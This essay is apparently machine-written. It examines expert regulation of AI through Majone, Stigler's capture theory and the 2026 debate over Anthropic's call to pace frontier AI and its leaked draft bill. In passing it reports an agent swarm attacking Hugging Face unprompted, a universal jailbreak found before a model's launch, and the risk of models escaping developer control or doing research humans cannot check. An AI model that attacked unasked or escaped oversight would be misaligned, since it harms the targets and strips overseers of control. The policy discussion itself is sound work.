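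Majone also wanted politicians to be able to overrule an agency, but not easily. When Germany's Cartel Office refused a merger, the companies could apply to the economics minister, who had to weigh the office's findings against the benefits to the whole economy and obtain the opinion of a second independent body. This procedure made interference so conspicuous that ministers rarely tried it. Majone reasoned that an agency isn't really independent if politicians can overrule it too easily, and that it loses legitimacy if overruling it is too hard. He thought the European Central Bank was close to being too hard to overrule, because changing its status requires the unanimous consent of the member states.

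Since June 2026, most American agencies have lacked one of these protections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The court overturned the 1935 precedent that Majone had cited to explain what made American regulators independent.

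### The argument applied to AI

Sunstein has since proposed an expert regulator for AI in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The commission would preferably have five members and could investigate companies, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts would review its rules and penalties. Sunstein is unsure whether it should also license companies.

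Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body closer to the industry, modelled on FINRA, which American brokers fund to regulate them under a federal regulator's supervision. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deploying the models in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).

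Speed is the best argument for either design. No legislature can debate each new model within thirty days, and the EU took eight years to pass a new law after a court ruling on gene-edited plants. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls Congress unprepared. She wants an immediate requirement for embedded independent reviewers and a bipartisan commission to work out the rest.

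Expertise is also scarce. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that the people who can test a frontier model properly increasingly work for private companies. It therefore makes sense to gather the experts the public sector can attract in one place. Their scarcity is also a reason to pay them well, though elected politicians may find high salaries hard to defend.

The need for secrecy is a more awkward argument for relying on independent experts. A detailed account of how a model can break into a hospital's network would help attackers, so it is unsuitable for open debate in a parliament. A body with early access to every company's models would also be a target for foreign spies. But Majone's controls depend on published reasons, and if an agency cannot publish its most important evidence, people have to trust it on the decisions they are least able to check. Sunstein suggests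 that the commission's first report might have a classified and an unclassified version. Judges or a small committee of legislators could read the classified version, but everyone else would have to trust them.

Independence is hard to arrange. Sunstein concedes that Congress probably can't create an independent commission after the Supreme Court's ruling, and suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss a commission's members without cause. Nobody could enforce that promise. By Majone's reasoning, this leaves the original problem unsolved, because delegation was supposed to replace promises that politicians can break.

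In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) proposes bypassing the president altogether. A private board would write safety standards and a corps of auditors would check that companies follow them, a system modeled on accounting. The international accounting board began as a club of the profession, but since 2001 its members have worked full time and had no ties to firms, and a foundation they do not control pays their salaries. Securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but have no say over its standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

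A president could not sack such a board. But governments made the accounting standards compulsory, and a government could decline to require a safety standard it disliked. Accountants had also measured money for centuries before anyone wrote international rules for it, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' writers say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". An auditor can confirm that a company ran the required test without knowing whether the test detects the danger.

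### When success is invisible

Majone counted results among the main sources of legitimacy for unelected bodies. A central bank can cite the inflation rate as evidence of its results, but an agency that exists to prevent a rare disaster has much less evidence to offer.

Suppose the chance of a major AI disaster is 2% a year without oversight and 1% with it. If the disaster would do £10 billion of damage, oversight prevents an average of £100 million of damage a year. But the chance of five years with no disaster is about 90% without oversight and about 95% with it, so people who live through five quiet years can hardly tell whether oversight is reducing the risk.

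A person might start out thinking that the oversight is equally likely to halve the risk of a disaster or to do nothing. After five years without a disaster, that person should be only about 51% confident that the oversight works, and reaching 75% would take about 108 such years. A disaster during the first five years should cut the person's confidence to about 34%, although there is a 5% chance of one even if the oversight works exactly as described. Meanwhile, the product delays and lost revenue caused by oversight are visible every year.

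Breyer hoped that a competent agency would gradually build public confidence, and he cited Americans' high regard for their military. The comparison doesn't help him much here, because people can see the result of a war, whereas an agency that prevents disasters succeeds when nothing happens.

The agency can show its competence in other ways. Gadinis recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safeguards) and published the result. A record of flaws found and fixed is evidence of competence, and it accumulates much faster than years without a disaster. But it does not show how many disasters the flaws would have caused, and an agency could pad it with trivial flaws. Outsiders could make the record more convincing by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many the agency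 finds.

### Who sets the acceptable risk

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria under proposals to evaluate companies' internal models, and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Even perfect tests would leave these questions open. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe and will probably speed up the treatment of common diseases. Experts can refine both estimates, but whether to release the model still depends on how people weigh the patients against the possible victims, and technical training doesn't help with that judgment.

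Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) made a related objection to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that many of the fears he treats as irrational express people's ideas of a good society. If so, handing decisions to insulated experts excludes the public's values along with its mistakes.

Sunstein accepts that citizens' considered values should prevail in a democracy and wants to screen out only their errors of fact. Majone held that when an agency's decisions seriously affect other goals, as when an environmental rule eliminates jobs, only elected politicians should resolve the conflict. Together, their views suggest that the legislature should set the acceptable level of danger, for example one chance in 10,000 a year of an accident that kills a thousand people, and experts should judge which AI models meet it. This arrangement works well when experts can measure the risk. Voters can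 understand such a number and vote out the legislators who chose it.

However, legislatures often prefer to leave such choices to others. Majone himself reviewed two theories of why they delegate so broadly. One is that vague laws save legislators the work of agreeing on details, and the other is that such laws let them avoid blame for the results. The European directive on GM releases did not define "adverse effects", so regulators had to decide what counted. A law against "unreasonable" AI risks would similarly leave testers to decide which risks were unreasonable.

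A precise limit, by contrast, is useless if nobody can measure whether it has been exceeded. When competent evaluators disagree widely about the danger, the agency has to decide which estimate to act on, and that decision involves much of the value judgement that the legislature meant to keep for itself. Lawmakers could settle some of it in advance. An article in Lawfare recommends a *maximin* rule for AI, under which policymakers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But restricting AI has bad outcomes too, such as a ten-year delay to a cure, and somebody still has to judge which catastrophes are plausible enough to count.

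The law could instead require the agency to publish the range of estimates and, when the range is very wide, to send the decision to a minister who must give reasons in public. That would keep the value judgement with someone voters can remove. It would also return the most uncertain and contested cases to the politicians whose resolve Majone doubted.

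## The case that AI safety warnings are a bid for power

Majone and Breyer wanted to protect regulators from voters and politicians, but the Chicago economist George Stigler thought the regulated industry was the bigger problem. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually seeks regulation and gains more from it than the public does. Companies may want subsidies or fixed prices from the state, but rules that keep out new competitors can be worth more to them. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

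Suppose a rule adds a dollar to every air ticket. Someone who flies twice a year loses two dollars, too little to be worth finding out about the rule, while a handful of airlines share tens of millions and have a strong reason to defend it. Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks and where railways mostly hauled goods over distances too long for trucks of the time to compete. Limits were also higher where the roads were better, so engineering had some influence.

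Stigler paid little attention to people who support a rule on principle. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added them to Stigler's account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South campaigned to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. A politician could take the bootleggers' money and justify the closures with the Baptists' reasons. None of this required the two groups to conspire or the Baptists to lie.

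The bootleggers' profit depended on the details of the law, since one that stopped people drinking on Sundays would have ended their best day of business. Who profited from an American clean air law of 1977 also depended on its details. New power stations could have cut their sulphur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Congress instead required them to remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned, so they had to install expensive equipment and had less reason to buy western coal. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, traced this rule to an alliance between environmentalists, who were responding to real pollution, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, whose mines the rule protected.

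### The call to slow down

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because he thought the industry was "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that since the summer AI had been doing much more of the work of building its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He conceded that the attack had hurt no one and done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

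Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators continuous access to their work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei was not proposing to stop training new models. He also noted that critics had accused Anthropic of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture" over earlier calls for regulation.

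According to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by the political scientist Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to back an international slowdown.

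Critics on the right and the left made much the same accusation. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The columnist Erick Erickson quoted him in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). On the left, Wimbish and Dayen also wrote of "cartelization" in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026). They suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be financial, because Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money so fast.

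The word "cartel" had some basis. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing on how fast each will improve its product, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Suppose two rivals each spend $20 billion a year trying to overtake each other. If both cut their spending to $12 billion, each can keep its place and save $8 billion, whether or not AI is dangerous, while their customers wait longer for better models. If AI is dangerous, the same agreement also gives both companies time for safety work that neither could stop to do alone without falling behind. An outsider who sees only the agreement can't tell whether it is meant to save money or to make AI safer.

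### Four accusations

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a reply to the critics by the blogger Scott Alexander, distinguishes several versions of their accusation. In the *hype* version, companies call their products dangerous to make them seem powerful, since a model capable of killing everyone should also be capable of doing a customer's paperwork. In the *distraction* version, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the most popular version, *exclusion of rivals*, companies persuade the government that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with the technology.

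Some critics also objected to rule by an unelected circle. In *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, Strom (2026) complained that an outside non-profit would in effect become the industry's regulator. He compared the campaign to the response to COVID, in which he believed officials used fear of a partly real danger to increase their power.

The accusation of hype is about motives, so evidence that people believe their own warnings counts against it. The other three accusations can be true even if everyone is sincere. A sincere warning can draw attention away from other issues, and it can lead to a rule that shuts out competitors or gives power to people nobody chose, just as sincere Baptists helped bootleggers by supporting bans on alcohol sales.

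### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought the stories of a corporate plot were "clearly false" for three reasons. The first was that experts with no stake in the companies were worried too. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, also began campaigning. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

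This is good evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell their products. Academics may gain grants and status if people think their field could decide the fate of humanity, but that is a much weaker incentive than owning part of an AI company. Some of Alexander's other witnesses lost money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

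Alexander next argues that the warnings came before the companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually work with an international body like NATO.

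These dates are hard to reconcile with the hype charge, at least in Amodei's case. They also weaken the suspicion that he devised the cooperation plan to protect Anthropic, because he wanted companies to cooperate years before Anthropic existed. But someone can hold a belief honestly for years and later find it profitable. The evidence about Amodei also doesn't apply to everyone who agreed with him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but says this is not true of Altman or Musk.

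Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events that September partly support him. Altman said he would not take OpenAI public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", and within days of Coxon's resignation Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. A company that only wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it. Still, Karpf had already remarked that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and the warnings did not keep investors away when Anthropic went public in November. The Associated Press reported that the share offering was the largest on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

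### How much to believe an interested warning

People who suspect a company of exploiting fear can still learn something from its warnings. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger is real, and the company gives a warning in 90% of the cases where there is danger and 20% of the cases where there is none. In 1,000 cases, the 300 dangerous ones produce 270 warnings and the 700 safe ones produce 140. The danger is real in 270 of the 410 cases with a warning, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 66%.

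Now suppose there is an even chance that the source is strategic and warns 80% of the time regardless of the facts. On average, the source then warns in 85% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones. That makes 255 warnings of real dangers and 350 false alarms, so a warning raises the estimate only to about 42%.

The suspicious listener should still become more worried, but by 12 percentage points instead of 36. The listener should also become more suspicious, because strategic sources give 400 of the 605 warnings, which raises the chance that this source is strategic from 50% to about 66%. A company that keeps warning people without giving them anything to check may mostly teach them that it always warns. Karpf noticed something similar in the reception of Amodei's essay, which looked responsible to people who already trusted Amodei and like more salesmanship to people who didn't.

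A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with nothing to gain. If an unaffiliated expert who is as reliable as the honest source also warns of the danger, the estimate rises from 42% to about 77%. The expert must have reached that conclusion independently, because repeating what the company said adds no evidence. Alexander's survey of 1,580 researchers is therefore more useful to a sceptic than another essay by a chief executive. However, the researchers' answers are not all independent, because many of them have read the same arguments.

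The result also depends on assuming that a strategic company would usually warn. Companies generally reassure the public about what they sell, as sellers of genetically modified crops did. If a strategic source would warn only 10% of the time, a warning should raise the estimate to about 59%, nearly as much as a warning from a source known to be honest would. Alexander's claim that the plot would be foolish amounts to saying that the 80% in the example is much too high.

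### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

None of this settles whether the warnings distract the public from AI's immediate harms, which they could do whatever the motive behind them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how much different dangers worried them.

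Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, such as biased software. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms to begin with.

The experiments are good evidence about individual readers soon after they see a few headlines. Legislators and editors are in a different position, because committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space. Wimbish and Dayen complained that Democrats in Congress had panicked about the end of the world when they could have used existing laws. Hoes and Gilardi's results do not rule that out. To test it, researchers would have to count what legislators and agencies stopped doing after the warnings began.

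### The draft bill

Alexander published his reply on 15 October. The next day, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft was last edited on 29 September. Anthropic was therefore still working on it more than two weeks after Amodei's call to slow down.

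According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators under the draft would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to seek an order from a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days. The draft would also override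 some state laws.

The loudest complaint in October came from people who shared Amodei's fears and thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. In September the critics had expected the company to seek strict rules that would burden its rivals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thought the draft might even make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were, and that it read as if Anthropic's business interests had won.

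An industry can gain from a weak rule as well as a strict one, especially if the weak rule replaces stronger state laws or makes Congress feel it has dealt with the problem. Anthropic also had a particular reason to want a court to check the Commerce Department's power, because the department had banned one of Anthropic's models for two weeks in June. That reason is not necessarily selfish, since an official who can withdraw any company's product without convincing a judge might use the power to punish a company for its politics.

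Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, made a similar point in a public reply. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn the newer ideas in Amodei's essay into legislation. He also promised to narrow the override of state laws. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic conceded the wording on this point was "not precise enough".

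The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, disputed Cimino's comparison of the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety. He answered that a judge can issue a temporary workplace safety order before the employer knows about the case, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that an evaluator picked by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it.

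The draft gives less support to the charge of excluding rivals. Erickson had argued that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb and start-ups cannot. A $10 million audit would hardly matter to a company with $50 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of one with $20 million. But Rijo reports that the draft had a revenue threshold of $500 million as well as a threshold for the computing power used in training. In California's law, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the draft's revenue threshold worked the same way, most start-ups would have avoided the cost of audits.

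A limit on the speed of progress is a more plausible way to protect the leading companies. If every company could improve its models only at a set rate, the leaders would stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was reassuring companies that feared falling behind, but his critics could quote this as an admission. However, a limit that applied only to the most capable models would let everyone else catch up and would hurt the leaders most.

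### Amodei's answer in November

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These proposals went further than the leaked draft. A sceptic could say that he was adjusting to a Congress more likely to regulate, while Cimino said that the newer ideas had needed more time. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf had accused him of wanting this kind of self-regulation.

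Amodei defended Anthropic's record, writing that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he admitted "many mistakes". Commercial sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays, but they don't show that a particular rule is good for anyone besides Anthropic.

Amodei also explained why he wants Anthropic to be a leading company. He argued that other companies copy a leader's safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers, so a careful company does more good by leading, even though leading also speeds up the field. He called this "a real tension". His theory makes the question of motives harder to answer, perhaps even for him, because anyone who accepts it will regard most things that help Anthropic succeed as good for safety too.

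Amodei's new essay did not win over his critics on the right. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described him as once again asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier AI company, and wrote that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Who chose the evaluators?

Alexander's arguments are weakest against the charge of rule by an unelected circle. The fact that hundreds of academics are worried is evidence that the danger may be real, but it does not give anyone the right to decide what should be done about it.

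Amodei had named METR as the kind of group that might place evaluators inside the companies. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators and how much. He argued that they aren't independent if the money comes from Anthropic's backers, and that if they earn a fifth of what the companies' engineers earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Amodei had pointed out that banks also have supervisors working inside them, but Karpf noted that banks accept them because the government requires it.

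Erickson went further and described a network of donors. In his column, he points to Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic and also fund AI safety groups, and concludes that the company's owners are paying for the movement that wants to regulate it. The column's details may be unreliable. Erickson disclosed that Claude wrote nearly all of it, and it identifies Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first large funding round, although Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn. Both men did invest, so the overlap is real. But rich people who feared AI would probably fund safety research and also back the company that seemed most careful, so the overlap doesn't show that they were pretending to be afraid. It does mean that the people judging the danger might share assumptions that none of them would question.

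Landemore and Tang made a similar criticism without alleging bad faith. They argued that when companies hire the evaluators and set the thresholds for judging models, the evaluations cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A voter who trusts neither the companies nor the government has even less reason to feel reassured.

Several critics who agree on little else want to rely more on ordinary law. Strom wants to make AI companies liable for the harm they do. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively. Liability doesn't require courts to predict which models are dangerous, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets and victims who die can't be compensated.

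The commission's officials are also unelected, but the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them and Congress defined their powers by statute, whereas an evaluator invited by a company has only the authority that the company grants. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress could act on that view without rejecting the warnings. It could write the thresholds itself, charge the companies a levy and have a public body choose and pay the evaluators. Some evaluators might still come from METR, but their pay and access would no longer depend on the company they were examining.

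## The case for bringing citizens into risk decisions

Even if Congress wrote the thresholds for AI models and a public body chose and paid the evaluators, the evaluators would still look for some harms and not others, and no experiment can determine which ones they should look for. Advocates of public participation therefore argue that experts make value choices when they frame a risk, before they estimate anything, and that citizens should help choose what experts study, as well as respond to the findings.

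### Value choices in the framing

The sociologist Brian Wynne developed this argument from Europe's treatment of GM crops. In *Creating Public Alienation*, Wynne (2001) objected to the way officials sorted public concerns into two kinds. They sent claims about harm to scientists, who usually found no evidence for them, and they called the rest "ethics" and treated it as private conviction. But many people, including those in the focus groups that Marris and colleagues ran, had concerns that fitted neither category and that studies showing no harm did not address. They doubted that anyone could foresee all the effects of a new kind of organism, and they wanted to know who was pushing the technology, why, and who would be responsible for unforeseen effects.

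Wynne had long criticised the *deficit model*, the view that people oppose a technology, or distrust experts on it, because they lack scientific knowledge. He wrote in an earlier article that blaming public ignorance "only encourages more public alienation", and he thought officials then took this alienation as proof that they were right to worry about the public. Wynne (2006) added that institutions kept reviving the deficit model after officially dropping it, for instance by holding public consultations to restore trust in plans they did not intend to change.

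In 1995 researchers at Lancaster University, where Wynne worked, predicted that GM food would sooner or later run into serious trouble with the public. They and the Green Alliance, an environmental group, then held three meetings with regulators, companies and campaigners. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, whose parent body had funded the research, reported that none of the three groups was confident in the regulation of GM organisms and that the meetings exposed major gaps in responsibility. Britain did not start closing one gap of this kind, in responsibility for the weedkillers used with the crops, until 1998. The participants spoke for organised interests and were not a sample of the public, but in a few days of discussion they had found a weakness that the approval procedure was not designed to find.

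Outsiders sometimes know relevant facts too. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers there from selling sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, based on how caesium behaves in clay. But in the acid peat of the hills, grass could keep absorbing the caesium, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. Wynne found that scientists had also fenced sheep into small plots for an experiment, although farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason. This is a good argument for consulting people with relevant experience, which in AI might mean nurses or network administrators, but a weaker one for consulting people chosen at random.

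In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff argued that risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and similar methods, which she called "technologies", concentrate on what experts can measure and neglect the unknown. She wanted governments to supplement them by examining framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For software that decides which patients a hospital sees first, framing concerns whether the problem is really a badly ordered queue or a shortage of nurses. Vulnerability concerns which patients a mistake would hurt most, perhaps those who can't describe their symptoms well. Distribution concerns who gets the savings and who suffers the errors, and learning concerns how anyone would find out that the software was failing. Engineers can help to answer all of these questions, but not with the accuracy figures they would normally report.

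Stirling agreed that experts' framing contains value choices, but he did not think participation automatically exposes them. In *Opening up or closing down?*, he distinguished assessments that aim to *close down* a decision by delivering one recommendation from those that aim to *open up* the decision by setting out several defensible options and the assumptions behind each. When competent evaluators disagree widely about a model's danger, a report that closes down the decision picks one estimate and recommends release or delay, while a report that opens it up explains which estimate and which values would justify each choice.

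A committee of scientists can widen or narrow the range of options under discussion, and so can a panel of citizens. Stirling argued that analysis and participation are equally open to "instrumental framing", in which whoever commissions the exercise wants it to justify a decision. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling (2012) described public engagement as a way to be more rigorous as well as more democratic, since outsiders question assumptions that specialists share. But a company that wants no restrictions can point to a published list of defensible options as evidence that nobody knows anything.

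### The analytic-deliberative process

*Deliberative risk governance* combines scientific analysis with structured discussion among affected people. Its best-known blueprint is *Understanding Risk* (1996), written by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The committee thought agencies too often finished their analysis and only then summarised it for everyone else. It wanted agencies to alternate between analysis, which uses methods that other experts can check, and deliberation, in which people discuss the issues, ask questions and try to persuade one another.

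An agency might have to decide who is allowed to use an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The process begins with *problem formulation*. The agency might first ask whether the model is dangerous, but hospital technicians could point out that they need it before attackers get something similar. The question then becomes who should have it first. In *process design*, officials and participants settle who takes part, how long they have and how they will handle disagreement. They then *select options and outcomes*. The options might include general release, release to vetted defenders and no release. The outcomes to study might include successful attacks, the time needed to repair flaws and the cost to small firms that fail the vetting.

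The next stage is *information gathering*, in which evaluators run tests and estimate those outcomes while participants question the evaluators' assumptions. Finally, a *synthesis* describes what is known, what is uncertain and where people still disagree. Participants may return to an earlier stage if they learn something that changes the problem. The agency keeps its legal responsibility for the decision, so the process does not give anyone a veto.

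This would take months, and a leading AI model may be out of date by then. But the committee did not expect agencies to repeat the full process for every routine decision. An agency could deliberate at length about a rule for all models that find security flaws, then let its specialists apply the rule in days. That would work as long as new models resembled the ones the participants had in mind.

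### Matching the participants to the risk

In work that began in 2002, the German researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn and their colleagues developed a scheme for deciding how much participation a risk needs, based on what makes the risk hard to handle. Each step down the table brings more people into the discussion.

| Type of risk | What makes it hard | Who should discuss it |
|---|---|---|
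| Simple | Very little: the cause, the harm and the remedy are clear | Agency staff and the people directly affected |
| Complex | Many causes interact, so the harm is difficult to trace | Experts from different fields as well |
| Uncertain | Experts cannot settle how likely or how large the harm is | Industry and other organised interests as well, to decide how much caution is worth its cost |
| Ambiguous | People disagree about what the evidence means or which values matter | The wider public as well |

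British regulators treated herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape as a question for experts. Under this scheme, however, the risk was ambiguous, because they and Denmark disagreed about whether resistant weeds mattered.

AI may come to do most of the research that produces its successors, and people may lose the ability to check the results. This risk is complex because progress depends on computing power, ideas and experiments that affect one another. It is uncertain because even the directors of the AI Security Institute could not say how far or how fast the process would go. It is also ambiguous because some people would regard research that no human understands as a loss in itself, while others would mind only if it led to an accident, and patients waiting for a cure might gladly accept it. The scheme therefore calls for public participation, although specialists would still do most of the work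 of estimating the danger.

The weak point is how risks are classified, because an agency that wants to avoid a public argument can call a risk merely complex and invite only scientists. Renn's answer was to have assessors, managers and interested groups classify each risk together at the start, but someone also has to choose the members of that group.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang's September 2026 essay applies the case for participation to the slowdown that Amodei wanted. They describe two races, one between American AI companies and one between the United States and China, and point out that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding rules at home. They think such races are more like a *stag hunt* than the prisoner's dilemma many people see in them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. In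 Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that the others will.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs each get a benefit worth 10 if both slow down, a lab that races gets 4 whatever the other does, and a lab that slows down alone gets nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice for a lab that thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. If five labs must all slow down to get the benefit, each needs to be about 80% sure that each of the other four will. More trust would solve the problem without a world government having to punish anybody.

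Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a lab whose rival slows down can also slow down, for a payoff of 10, or race, for a payoff of 20 that falls to nothing if its model causes a disaster. The lab would do better to slow down only if it put the chance of disaster above 50%. An executive who thinks the chance is 5% will want to race even if the rival is certain to slow down. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". Their argument should persuade people who already believe the warnings, but it gives others no reason to cooperate.

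To trust one another, competitors in the AI race need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all find credible. Evaluators inside the labs could verify what each competitor is doing. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for choosing citizens by lot. The Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) explains that random selection confers legitimacy because it gives everyone a chance to serve. Organisers usually invite a large random sample, then draw members from those who accept, using quotas to match the population in traits such as age, sex and education. People who accept tend to be more interested in the subject, and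 quotas can't fully correct for that. The organisers of a 2021 global assembly on climate used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world, found candidates near each and drew 100 members from them. If an AI assembly had 1,000 members and followed population strictly, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. American politicians who distrust a board of experts in San Francisco might distrust such an assembly just as much.

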